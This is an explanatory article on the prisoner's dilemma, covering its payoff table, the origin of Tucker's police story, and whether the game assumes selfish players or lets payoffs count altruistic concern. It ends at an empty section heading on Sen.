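# Does the prisoner's dilemma assume selfish players? The police story, and what altruism does to the game

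## What is the prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each pick one of two actions without knowing what the other has picked. One of the actions is better for each player whatever the other does, but if both take it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners that gave the game its name. People have since used it to model arms races, price wars, tariffs and the overgrazing of common land.

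### The story and its table

The police arrest two members of a gang and put them in separate cells. The evidence is enough to convict both of a minor offence, but not of the serious crime the police suspect them of, so the police make each prisoner the same offer. If both keep silent, each will serve one year for the minor offence. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies will go free and the other will serve three years. If both testify, each will serve two years. The prisoners cannot communicate, and each must decide before learning what the other has done. They will never meet again, so neither can later punish or reward the other.

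Call the prisoners A and B. Four things can happen:

| | B keeps silent | B testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | A serves 1 year, B serves 1 year | A serves 3 years, B goes free |
| **A testifies** | A goes free, B serves 3 years | A serves 2 years, B serves 2 years |

A does not know what B will do, but can consider each possibility in turn. If B keeps silent, A serves one year by keeping silent and none by testifying, so testifying is better. If B testifies, A serves three years by keeping silent and two by testifying, so testifying is better again. Game theorists call testifying a dominant choice because it is best for A whatever B does.

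B faces the same offer and can reason the same way, so both testify and each serves two years. If both had kept silent, each would have served one. Both prisoners prefer mutual silence to the result they get, even though neither made a mistake.

Even if A is certain that B will say nothing, A does better by testifying, since going free beats a year in prison. Mistrust therefore doesn't explain why the prisoners testify. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, a critical history of game theory, makes this point by noting that neither player faces any dilemma in choosing; the trouble is the outcome their choices produce together. Talking beforehand doesn't help either, as long as the prisoners still choose separately and nothing holds them to what they said, because a promise doesn't change the prison terms in the table.

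Testifying shortens A's own sentence by one year, from one to none if B is silent and from three to two if B testifies. It lengthens B's sentence by two years, from one to three if B is silent and from none to two if B testifies. B's testimony affects the two sentences in the same way, with the roles swapped. If both testify, each prisoner therefore saves one year through their own testimony but serves two more because of the other's, and ends up a year worse off than if both had stayed silent. Economists call the harm that A's choice does to B an external effect, meaning an effect on someone else that the person choosing does not take into account.

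Another objection to the argument for testifying is that the prisoners are in identical positions, so two rational prisoners must reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then one year each or two years each, and a rational prisoner will choose silence. Amadae gives this reasoning to a character called the Platonic Reasoner. Most game theorists reject it. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the economist David Levine uses the example of a laboratory experiment, where what one person does in a private booth cannot cause a stranger in another booth to do the same. If A's choice doesn't affect B's, A should compare the outcomes within each column of the table, and testifying gives A the shorter sentence in both. The dispute is about how a rational person should reason, not about the prisoners' motives, since the Platonic Reasoner may care only about getting a short sentence.

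### The general form

The argument does not depend on the prison setting, and game theorists call the two choices cooperate and defect. In the police story, a prisoner who keeps silent cooperates with the other prisoner, not with the police, and a prisoner who testifies defects. The word "cooperate" does not imply that the players have agreed on anything.

Four letters stand for the results a player can get. T, the temptation, is the result of defecting while the other cooperates. R, the reward, comes from mutual cooperation, and P, the punishment, from mutual defection. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating alone. Since fewer years are better, it helps to write a sentence as a negative number:

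| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| **You defect** | T = 0 | P = −2 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when, for both players,

T > R > P > S.

T > R means that defecting is the better reply to a player who cooperates, and P > S means that it is the better reply to a player who defects. Together they make defection dominant. R > P means that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Without it, they would have no reason to regret both defecting. If either T > R or P > S fails, a player may have reason to cooperate, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

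The game depends only on how each suspect ranks the four possible outcomes. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of a standard textbook, gives the suspects one year each if both stay silent, three each if both inform, and four for the one who stays silent alone. CORE Econ's *Dominant strategy equilibrium and the prisoners’ dilemma*, part of a free economics course, uses one, five and ten years for the same outcomes. The sentences are longer, but the ranking is the same, and informing is still the best reply to either choice by the other suspect. The outcomes could be numbered 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, or given any other four numbers in the same order, and a player who cares only about the order would make the same choice.

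The CORE Econ course also has a version without crime. Two farmers with neighbouring fields, Anil and Bala, each choose how to control insect pests. They can either use a cheap chemical that kills every insect for miles and leaks into the water they share, or bring in beneficial insects that eat the pests. If both use beneficial insects, each earns 3. If both use the chemical, the water needs costly filtering and each earns 2. If only one uses the chemical, that farmer earns 4 and the neighbour, whose beneficial insects die, earns 1. So T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and both farmers use the chemical.

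### Equilibrium

An equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists often call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking, for each outcome, whether either player would gain by switching.

Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because A could testify and go free instead of serving a year. If A is silent and B testifies, A could cut three years to two by testifying as well, so that outcome is not an equilibrium either, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Mutual testimony is the only equilibrium of the game, because neither prisoner can gain by switching alone. Either one who switched to silence would serve three years instead of two.

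Dominance is a stronger condition than equilibrium. If each player has a dominant choice, the outcome in which both make it must be an equilibrium, but a game can have equilibria without any dominant choices. For example, you want to drive on whichever side of the road everyone else uses. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but neither side is best whatever the others do. A driver therefore needs to know what other people will do, while a prisoner in the police story can choose without predicting what the other will do or judging how clever or decent they are. As Steven Kuhn notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dominance argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

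In an equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, but the outcome need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do worse at the equilibrium than they would have if both had chosen differently.

### Material payoff and utility

Osborne gives another example, in which two friends work on a joint project and each can work hard or goof off. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather goof off when the other works hard and their other preferences also fit that game. Osborne notes that if each would rather work hard when the other does, they are playing a different game. The project, the hours of labour and the finished result may be the same in both games, but the friends rank the outcomes differently.

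A material payoff is what a player concretely receives, such as money or years in jail. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by everything the player cares about, which may include other people.

Suppose a prisoner would serve an extra month to spare a brother a year. If the prisoner faced twelve months and the brother twenty-four, the prisoner would accept a trade that changed the sentences to thirteen and twelve. The new outcome has a lower material payoff for the prisoner, who spends a month longer in prison, but a higher utility, because the prisoner prefers it.

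If we write 1 for the first outcome and 2 for the second, those numbers are utilities. They show only that the prisoner prefers the second outcome. Levine stresses that an analyst assigns such numbers to keep track of what a person would choose, and that they are not units of happiness measurable in the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* similarly distinguishes a consequence, such as a sum of money or a feeling of guilt, from the player's evaluation of it.

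The word "payoff" can mean either a material payoff, such as years in prison, or a utility, which causes a lot of confusion. The table of sentences above lists material payoffs. People disagree about whether the entries that make a game a prisoner's dilemma should be years or utilities, and the two can rank the outcomes differently for the prisoner with the brother.

### Self-interest and altruism

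A player is self-interested if their utility depends only on their own material payoff. Such a player need not be cruel or greedy. Two self-interested prisoners wish each other no harm; each is indifferent to how long the other spends in jail. A prisoner who keeps silent may still be self-interested, for example if they fear a beating from the gang. The police story has to rule out such reprisals because they would change what each prisoner stands to gain or lose.

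An altruistic player is one whose utility goes up when the other player's material payoff goes up. Altruism in this sense comes in degrees. CORE Econ's *Social preferences* has the example of Zoë, a student who wins £200 and, caring somewhat about her flatmate Yvonne, keeps £140 and gives away £60. She is an altruist, though she plainly puts herself first. A simple way to write down the degree is to give the other person's material payoff a weight, w:

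utility = own material payoff + w × the other's material payoff.

Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of university lecture slides, uses the same formula with a Greek letter for the weight. At w = 0 the second term vanishes and the player is self-interested. At w = 1 the player counts the other's payoff as much as their own. The prisoner with the brother lies somewhere in between. The trade gives the prisoner one more month in prison and the brother twelve fewer, so it raises the prisoner's utility if 12w is greater than 1, which means any w above one twelfth is enough for the prisoner to accept it.

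The formula requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because adding months together only makes sense if the amounts mean something. It also leaves out much of what people care about. Some people want equal outcomes, while others are spiteful or envious and dislike seeing others do well. Some keep a promise or stand by a group for reasons that have little to do with how many months anyone serves. Amadae imagines a captured commando who keeps silent for the sake of partner, country and honour, whatever the consequences.

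### The question about the prisoners

The argument that testifying is dominant compared only A's own sentences: no years against one if B stays silent, and two against three if B testifies. It left out B's sentence, which A's testimony lengthens by two years in both cases. Leaving it out is correct if A is self-interested, because A then gives those two years zero weight.

Amadae observes that the prisoners in the usual account judge every outcome only by their own time in jail. Neither the prisoner with the brother nor the commando would judge outcomes that way. Does the dilemma require prisoners who consider only their own sentences?

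## Where does the police story come from, and how does it make the prisoners selfish?

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher had two of their colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma for pennies, with no story attached. Tucker added the police, the cells and the offer that May, when he had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

### The game before the prisoners

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people who cannot make binding agreements would learn to reach a game's equilibrium, as Steven Kuhn explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They gave the theory a hard test by choosing a game whose equilibrium pays much less than cooperation. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reproduces the payoffs, in pennies per round, for two players known as Row and Column:

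| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row ½, Column 1 | Row −1, Column 2 |
| **Row defects** | Row 1, Column −1 | Row 0, Column ½ |

The two players receive different amounts, but T > R > P > S for both. The same pair played 100 rounds and told each other nothing except their choices. Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents if both had always defected, compared with 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents.

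Those earnings are enough to work out how often both players cooperated. Compared with a round in which both defect, mutual cooperation earns each player an extra half cent. If Row defects alone, Row earns one cent more and Column one and a half cents less. If Column defects alone, Row earns one cent less and Column one and a half cents more. Over the 100 rounds, Row earned 40 cents more than constant mutual defection would have paid, and Column earned 15 cents more. These totals are possible only if both cooperated in 60 rounds and Row defected alone in ten more rounds than Column did.

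One of the players was the economist Armen Alchian, according to a story by another economist, Barkley Rosser, that Econlib (2013) reprinted. Rosser, writing more than sixty years after the game, says Alchian's opponent, a mathematician, tried cooperating first. Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and the cooperation broke down just before the end.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally settle on the equilibrium. They thought that what Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, called a "split-the-difference principle" would describe such behaviour better. Nash disagreed, writing to them that the players had played one long game rather than 100 separate ones, and that a strategy in the long game includes how to react to what the other player has done. Defecting every time is still its only equilibrium. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because nothing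 comes after it, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning works back to the start. But Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason through like this. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects, their strategies are very close to an equilibrium in the 100-round game and are an equilibrium in a game with no known end.

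A player who expects to earn more in later rounds can follow that strategy without any kindness. We therefore can't learn much from sixty rounds of cooperation about whether the two colleagues cared for each other. Nash was surprised that the pair had cooperated so little. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. He suggested rotating the opponents and hiding all the choices until the end, so that no player could react to another. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and kept their own interpretation.

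### Tucker's handout

According to Roth, Tucker came across the game on Dresher's blackboard. When Stanford's psychology department asked him for a talk on game theory, he "decided to attach a story to the numbers", as the economist Eric Rasmusen puts it. He put the story on a one-page handout called "A Two-Person Dilemma".

Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García reprint the story in their 2014 law review article, *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* The police are holding two men separately on a charge of "a joint violation of law". They tell each man that if only one confesses, he will get a reward of one unit and the other will pay a fine of two. If both confess, each will pay a fine of one unit. Each man also has reason to believe that if neither confesses, both will go free.

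So T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2. The stakes in Tucker's story are a reward and fines rather than prison sentences, and are much closer to the pennies of the original experiment. Each number is exactly one higher than in the table of prison years now usually used to teach the game, so the differences between the payoffs are the same.

The story contains nothing about the men's motives. Tucker did not specify whether they were friends, brothers or rivals, whether they had committed the offence, or whether either cared what happened to the other. A reader has to assume that each man wants the highest number for himself to conclude that they will confess. Most people make that assumption about games without noticing, because they don't expect players in games like chess to feel sorry for their opponents.

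### The name and the prison sentences

Tucker's handout went unpublished for thirty years. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, recalls having trouble tracing the game's origin while writing a textbook in 1988. He asked the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who told him to write to Tucker, and Tucker referred him to an article containing the story.

Many writers also credit Tucker with the name. Kuhn thinks the mistake may come from a 1983 reprint of the handout that added the subtitle "The Prisoner's Dilemma". The earliest known use of the name in print is in *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who attributed the story to Tucker and described it as already popular. Somebody had evidently used the name before then, but the printed record does not show who.

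Luce and Raiffa told a fuller story, which Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García quote. A district attorney has separated two suspects. He is certain they are guilty of a specific crime but can't prove it. If neither confesses, he will book them on some minor trumped-up charge, such as illegal possession of a weapon. If both confess, he will prosecute both but recommend less than the most severe sentence. If only one confesses, that suspect will get lenient treatment for giving evidence and the other the full penalty.

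Their table, which Amadae reproduces, gives each suspect one year if neither confesses and eight years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect serves three months and the other serves ten years. The outcomes rank in the same order as Tucker's, but the amounts make confessing much harsher. If B keeps silent, A avoids nine months in prison by confessing and adds nine years to B's sentence. Someone who confesses on those terms must care very little about the other prisoner, or about anything else that might count against confessing.

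Luce and Raiffa wrote that the suspects' problem "might reduce to" this table. They were right to say "might", because the district attorney controls the sentences but not what the suspects think of them. The table fully describes the suspects' problem only if each suspect cares only about his own sentence.

### How later versions supply the motive

Kuhn fills this gap by telling the reader, before he describes the offer, that his prisoners value their own freedom far more than each other's welfare. The prisoners, Tanya and Cinque, have robbed a bank. Kuhn's assumption is weaker than saying that they care only about themselves. Tanya may be fond of Cinque, as long as she isn't fond enough to give up her own freedom for him.

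In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post about how people teach the game, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in the usual version "you're supposed to pretend that you're entirely selfish". He objects that people can't do this on request. Most readers, he argues, are at least a little troubled by the thought of an accomplice spending three years in prison, and would be happier if both kept silent than if they went free at the other's expense. On his account, readers who feel this way have not accepted the numbers in the table, even if the teacher has told them to imagine being selfish.

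Some versions of the story don't state the prisoners' motives. Econlib's *Prisoners’ Dilemma*, an encyclopedia article, goes straight from the offer to the conclusion that each suspect "can improve his own position by confessing". The example in LawShelf's *Cooperative Negotiation & The Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a lesson on negotiation, begins with the arrest of "you and a friend, Xeno". If you confess and Xeno stays silent, you go free and he spends eight years in jail. The example doesn't specify how close the friends are, but a reader who took the word "friend" seriously might well refuse to confess.

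The reasoning about sentences is the same in every version, so these omissions matter only when the writer moves from "confessing shortens your sentence" to "you should confess" or "you will confess". Kuhn states the assumption needed for that step, while LawShelf leaves readers to supply it, even though the story suggests otherwise.

### What the police setting contributes

The separate cells are an easy way to convey that the prisoners can't make a binding deal to stay silent. Talking alone would not change their prison sentences. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García ask what prisoners would do if they could bargain and make enforceable promises, which is a different game.

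Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, objected to treating people in other situations like prisoners in separate cells. Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) quotes a passage in which she points out that investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose. People who share a pasture or a fishery can usually talk to each other, and sometimes they can change the rules. She thought it was a mistake to assume that everyone in such a dilemma is trapped in it, because people's ability to change their situation varies.

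The arrest also makes it natural that the prisoners choose only once. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García note that Luce and Raiffa never state this condition explicitly. Readers assume it anyway, because the matter ends once the suspects answer the district attorney's offer. Flood and Dresher's experiment had 100 rounds, so a player who defected could suffer for it later, and Nash's explanation of the cooperation depended on those later rounds. A prisoner who chooses once has no such reason to keep silent. Apart from fear of the gang, which the usual story excludes, his only reasons would be ones that go beyond his own sentence, such as concern for his accomplice or a belief that informing is wrong. The players' motives therefore matter more in Tucker's story than in the experiment, where selfish and unselfish players might have done the same thing.

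Flood and Dresher could simply state the payoffs, but the reader of a story needs to know why confessing helps the prisoner who does it and hurts the other. A prosecutor who wants a confession and has power over the sentences explains both. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García think the story became popular partly because it resembles what prosecutors do when their evidence is weak. They offer leniency to a suspect who will testify, and they file extra charges to pressure those who won't. The prosecutor in the story appeals to self-interest by offering each prisoner a shorter sentence for themselves. Since the sentences are the only consequences in the story, it is easy to forget that a prisoner might care about anything else. The public may also gain from the confessions, but the payoff table includes only the two prisoners' sentences.

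The prisoners in the story don't have to be criminals. Tucker's two men have only been charged, and the philosopher Peter Singer has told the story with political prisoners. An innocent person could receive the same offer and face the same sentences.

### Did Tucker choose criminals because they seem selfish?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that Tucker probably chose prisoners deliberately, "to imply a relative lack of unselfish motivations". The suggestion contains two claims, one about what Tucker intended and one about how the story affects readers.

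The documents do not support the commenter's claim about Tucker's intent. Tucker already had the numbers from Dresher's blackboard and needed a situation to fit them. Kuhn says Tucker wanted to make the ideas accessible to an audience of psychologists. A police interrogation has two people who can't make a deal, a single decision and somebody with a reason to reward confession. That is enough to explain the choice without any view about the character of criminals. If Tucker had wanted his audience to think of the men as selfish, he could have said so, or at least made them guilty. Luce and Raiffa added seven years later that the district attorney was certain of their guilt. Rasmusen's recollections of his correspondence with Tucker cover where the story appeared, not why it is about prisoners. Tucker may still have had the thought and not written it down, but the commenter gives no evidence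 that he did.

The story's effect on readers is harder to judge. Criminals who betray an accomplice for a shorter sentence are familiar figures, and readers may accept such behaviour from a bank robber more easily than from a nurse. But criminals are also known for refusing to talk to the police. Rasmusen's readings for students of game theory include an excerpt from *Wise Guy*, Nicholas Pileggi's book about a Mafia member who has decided to testify against his associates. While he is still collecting his debts, they are wondering whether to kill him. Rasmusen remarks that criminal gangs depend heavily on repeated dealings, with violence always a threat. A story about gangsters therefore suggests loyalty and fear as readily as selfishness, and whoever tells it has to rule out loyalty and fear as motives.

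Kuhn's explicit sentence about Tanya and Cinque also counts against a strong effect, since he would hardly have needed it if making them bank robbers were enough to show that they put themselves first. Yudkowsky's complaint is further evidence against a strong effect. He thinks readers sympathise with the accomplice in spite of the crime, so he replaces the accomplice with an alien machine that wants only paperclips. A proper test would give two groups of readers the same payoffs, with criminals in one version and ordinary people in the other, and compare their choices. Neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter offers such a comparison. How real inmates play is a separate question, because readers may be wrong about criminals.

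### What a story adds to a table

In *The Parable of the Prisoners*, Guerra-Pujol (2013) says there are 78 possible games for two players with two choices each, and that the prisoner's dilemma has received far more attention than the rest. Rasmusen asks whether the credit for discovering it belongs to Flood and Dresher, who devised the table, or to Tucker, who devised the story, and leaves the question open. In 1992 he thought the story had given people a deeper understanding than the mathematics alone could.

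Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, argue that a table of numbers and labels becomes a model only when somebody says who the players are, what they are choosing between and how they value the results. They illustrate this with Chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve is humiliated. Because the story presents this as a test of courage, readers do not ask whether a driver might swerve to spare the other's life. Nobody states that the drivers are indifferent to each other, but the description allows no other reading.

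The same thing can happen when someone starts from a story and builds a table. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote of hunters who need everyone at their post to catch a deer, and of the man who abandons his post to chase a hare. A game theory textbook turns this into the stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to do what the other does and both do best by hunting the stag. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer point out that the textbook's hunters care only about the meat. The textbook leaves out their ethics and reputations, although it describes the changes as merely filling in a few details.

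In the prisoner's dilemma, the table came before the police story. In *The curious case of the prisoner's dilemma* (2007), quoted by Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer, the historian of economics Mary Morgan concludes that the text around the table, not the table itself, contains what economists assume about individual rationality. The text also contains the rules, for instance that the prisoners choose at the same time and without collaborating. In *Model Situations, Typical Cases, and Exemplary Narratives* (2012), she calls the prisoners "two thin model men" and identifies them with the rational economic men of older economic theory. If she is right, the prisoners' selfishness comes from economics and has little to do with the crime they are accused of.

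Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer disagree with her about rationality. They hold that the mathematical theory supplies methods for solving a game, such as eliminating choices that are worse whatever the other player does, and that the story gives reasons for using one method instead of another. This disagreement does not affect the point about selfishness. In the argument from dominance, a rational player picks the choice that leads to the results they prefer. Whether they prefer a short sentence for themselves or for both prisoners is a separate fact, which on either view has to come from the description of the situation.

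### The same game without criminals

The assumption of self-interest doesn't depend on the criminal setting. Kuhn gives an example without criminals. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. Bill is better off keeping his cap whatever Rose does, and the same is true of her, so they keep the caps they like less.

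A better-known version has two people who agree to trade in secret by leaving closed bags for each other to collect. Each is tempted to leave an empty bag, since doing so won't change what is in the other person's bag. Cheating in a trade is worse behaviour than keeping a cap, but neither version involves an arrest or an accomplice. Both need the same assumption about motives as the police story. Bill keeps his cap because he counts only the caps he ends up with. If he enjoyed Rose's pleasure in a second cap as much as his own, he might give his away.

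Amadae gives a table for the nuclear arms race with the same four numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union each get 3 by arming while the other disarms, 2 if both disarm, 1 if both arm and 0 by disarming alone. The numbers stand for each country's ranking of the outcomes. If each had preferred mutual disarmament to being the only one armed, the game would have been a stag hunt, with the same weapons and choices. An analyst who writes 3 for arming alone has made a judgement about what a government wants, and counting warheads cannot show whether that judgement is right.

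Amadae traces the habit of overlooking this step to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. She writes that a player's utility can in principle reflect everything the player values, but that in practice theorists need something they can observe and measure. Following von Neumann, they let the tangible payoff, such as money or prison time, stand in for the player's own valuation. Doing this with the prisoners makes them self-interested, even if their characters are never described. The table of prison sentences is the same for a prisoner who would gladly go free at the accomplice's expense and for one who would rather serve a year than see the accomplice serve three.

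## Do the numbers in the table stand for years in jail or for everything a player cares about?

Suppose the police make their offer to two kinds of prisoner. An indifferent prisoner cares only about their own sentence. A caring prisoner would serve an extra year to spare the accomplice two, though not to spare the accomplice just one. Both kinds face the same sentences, but they rank the four outcomes differently, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst:

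| | A's sentence | B's sentence | Ranking if A is indifferent | Ranking if A is caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A testifies, B keeps silent** | none | 3 years | 3 | 2 |
| **Both keep silent** | 1 year | 1 year | 2 | 3 |
| **Both testify** | 2 years | 2 years | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps silent, B testifies** | 3 years | none | 0 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by testifying if A is indifferent to B, and by keeping silent if A cares about B. Whether the dilemma assumes selfish players depends on whether its payoffs are the jail sentences or the players' rankings of the outcomes.

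### Years in jail

In the open-access textbook *Game Theory*, Bonanno (2015) starts with the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the prize money. If only one steals, that player takes all of it, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Whatever Steven does, Sarah never gets less money by stealing. Bonanno argues that it doesn't follow that she should steal, because that conclusion relies on an unstated assumption that she is "selfish and greedy". She might prefer sharing the money to leaving Steven with nothing.

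The police story has the same gap if the numbers are years in jail. To conclude that the prisoners will testify, we have to assume that each ranks the four outcomes by the length of their own sentence, shortest first. Selfish prisoners do this, but so do prisoners who care about each other only a little, as Kuhn's bank robbers may.

If the numbers stand for years in jail, anyone can check them. Likewise, an experimenter can pay people according to a table of money and see what they do, without first finding out what they want. On this reading, a prisoner who keeps silent out of altruism has cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma.

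### Everything the player cares about

Most game theorists say that the numbers are utilities. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, calls them "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that they represent how the player ranks the outcomes after weighing everything he or she cares about.

If A's ranking takes account of B's sentence, nothing in the definition of the game makes A selfish. Kuhn writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the payoffs don't represent self-interest, people who each rationally pursue any goals may achieve less than if they had not. Calling the players rational doesn't make them selfish either. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno defines a rational choice as the best one given a person's preferences and beliefs. He says economists generally accept that people can hold unreasonable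 beliefs, but not that a preference can be irrational.

This reading requires no assumption about selfishness, but it makes the table of jail sentences incomplete. Bonanno lists what a game consists of: the players, the choices open to each, the possible outcomes, a rule for which choices lead to which outcome, and each player's ranking of the outcomes. The police and the prosecutor settle everything on this list except the rankings, which depend on the prisoners. Textbooks usually combine an outcome and its ranking into a single number, so a reader who sees "−3" may not notice the assumption about how the prisoner feels about that outcome.

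### Binmore's argument that altruists are playing a different game

The British economist Ken Binmore, who treats the payoffs as utilities, separates modelling a game (writing down the players, their choices and their payoffs) from analysing it (working out what the players will do). He argues that anything that might influence a player has to go into the payoffs at the modelling stage. Someone analysing the game can't say that the players might cooperate out of kindness, because the payoffs already include their kindness. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes this argument and criticises part of it.

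So altruism cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma. A caring prisoner who keeps silent was never in the dilemma, because it requires a different ranking of the outcomes. If both prisoners are caring, both keep silent and both get the outcome they like best. They face the same sentences as in the usual story, but their preferences make it a different game.

Binmore also argues that the numbers come from what the players would choose. He calls the players Adam and Eve and their choices Dove (cooperate) and Hawk (defect). If Adam would choose Hawk knowing that Eve had chosen Dove, we give him a larger number for that outcome than for mutual Dove. If he would also choose Hawk knowing that she had chosen Hawk, we give him a larger number for mutual Hawk than for choosing Dove against her Hawk. Hawk is then dominant because of how we chose the numbers. Binmore thinks it is a mistake to say that Adam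 chooses Hawk because its utility is higher, when we gave it the higher utility because he would choose it. Economists call this approach revealed preference. In Binmore's view, the long debate about whether rational people might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma rests on "the simplest of misunderstandings", since anybody who would choose Dove is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Critics of revealed preference reply that a player's choices can't supply all the numbers. Hausman notes that each player in a prisoner's dilemma prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but no choice could reveal that preference, because the player doesn't control what the other does. Binmore's two questions about Adam establish that T > R and P > S, but not that R > P, because Adam never gets to choose between mutual Dove and mutual Hawk. Yet R > P is what makes the result regrettable. Lehtinen repeats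 another of Hausman's examples, about Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, who must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. He would rather she accepted than refused, but he can't show this through his choices because she decides which happens.

Lehtinen also objects that Adam has to choose without knowing what Eve has done, so asking what he would do if he knew changes the game, which Binmore forbids. He says we can still define utilities by what people would choose in imaginary situations, but then we are no longer inferring them from observed behaviour, which was the attraction of the approach. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the alternative view that preferences are real states of mind, which economists can postulate to explain behaviour as physicists postulate electrons.

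These criticisms leave most of the "different game" argument intact. Lehtinen agrees that players with these payoffs should defect, and that a theorist shouldn't bring in new motives halfway through the analysis. He disagrees only about what we can conclude when somebody cooperates. Usually the payoffs will have left out something the player cared about, but a person could also have exactly the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperate irrationally.

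### Hanson and Yudkowsky on teaching the game

In the 2008 post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky complained that the usual story tells readers to pretend to be selfish. The economist Robin Hanson argued for the utilities reading in a comment on the post. He wrote that the entries are "supposed to sum up everything you care about", including any concern for the other player's results. He said that nearly every textbook and lecture he knew got this right, but that students misunderstood it even after teachers had repeated it many times. He regarded this as a fact of life in teaching game theory.

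Yudkowsky answered that his complaint was about the illustration. However often a lecturer explains that the entries are utilities, he argued, the example still consists of prison sentences, which are not utilities for anyone who cares about the accomplice. He compared the explanation to telling a jury to ignore hindsight. He meant his paperclip machine to give readers the preferences in the table. Hanson accepted that it made the point clearer. In an introductory course he would still start with the police story, because students first need to understand the game at all, and he would add the finer point if there was time.

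The two men agree about what the numbers mean. A follow-up post from 2009, *The continued misuse of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, explains more exactly how the prison sentences mislead. Someone who feels compassion for a friend would enjoy going free at the friend's expense less than the table suggests. They would also feel less bad about being betrayed, since at least they hadn't informed on a friend. So T is lower and S is higher than the years imply. Both changes favour silence, and if they are large enough, testifying is no longer dominant.

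Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offers evidence of what students take away from the story. Much probably depends on how a teacher tells it. Kuhn says that Tanya and Cinque each put their own freedom first, and a reader can follow their reasoning without sharing that priority. A teacher who asks "What would you do?" is asking about the students' own preferences, which may be nothing like the ones in the table. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger when the story is told this way.

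### Can anyone test a theory that counts every motive?

If utilities include every possible motive, "rational players defect" looks like an empty claim, because a theorist can say that anyone who keeps silent must have been playing another game. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that adding enough terms to the utility function can make any behaviour look like the pursuit of some goal. He answers that the function has to predict something new, such as how the same people will behave in another game or after more practice. He thinks most of us will make small sacrifices for strangers, but he says that economists who add concern for others to the utility function to fit the behaviour of inexperienced players have not passed this test.

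Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, explains why a single experiment can't settle the matter. If an experimenter offers two people sums of money arranged like a prisoner's dilemma and one of them cooperates, that person may care about something besides their own money, may not be choosing rationally, or may have misunderstood the situation. The experiment shows that at least one of the usual assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge is wrong, but not which one. Lehtinen points out that if the experimenter assumes the players are rational and uses their choices to work out what they want, the same experiment can't also test whether they are rational.

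An experimenter could find the rankings separately, before the game, by asking A to choose between one year each and going free while B serves three, with nobody else making a decision. If A prefers one year each and then testifies even though B is certain to keep silent, the theory has made a wrong prediction. Lehtinen argues that this approach is difficult because people may value an outcome differently depending on how it came about, and a theorist can allow for this only by knowing a good deal about their psychology. For example, a prisoner might let a stranger serve three years but refuse to do it to an accomplice who has kept silent out of loyalty.

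The philosopher Francesco Guala (2006) argues in *Has game theory been refuted?* that theorists cannot absorb every awkward result by refining the players' preferences, and that a few recent experiments have refuted the theory. If he is right, game theory can be proved wrong even when the numbers stand for everything a player cares about. But the theory can't by itself predict how two arrested people will behave. That also requires knowing how they rank the outcomes, which the prosecutor's offer doesn't reveal.

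### Sen on acting against one's own preferences

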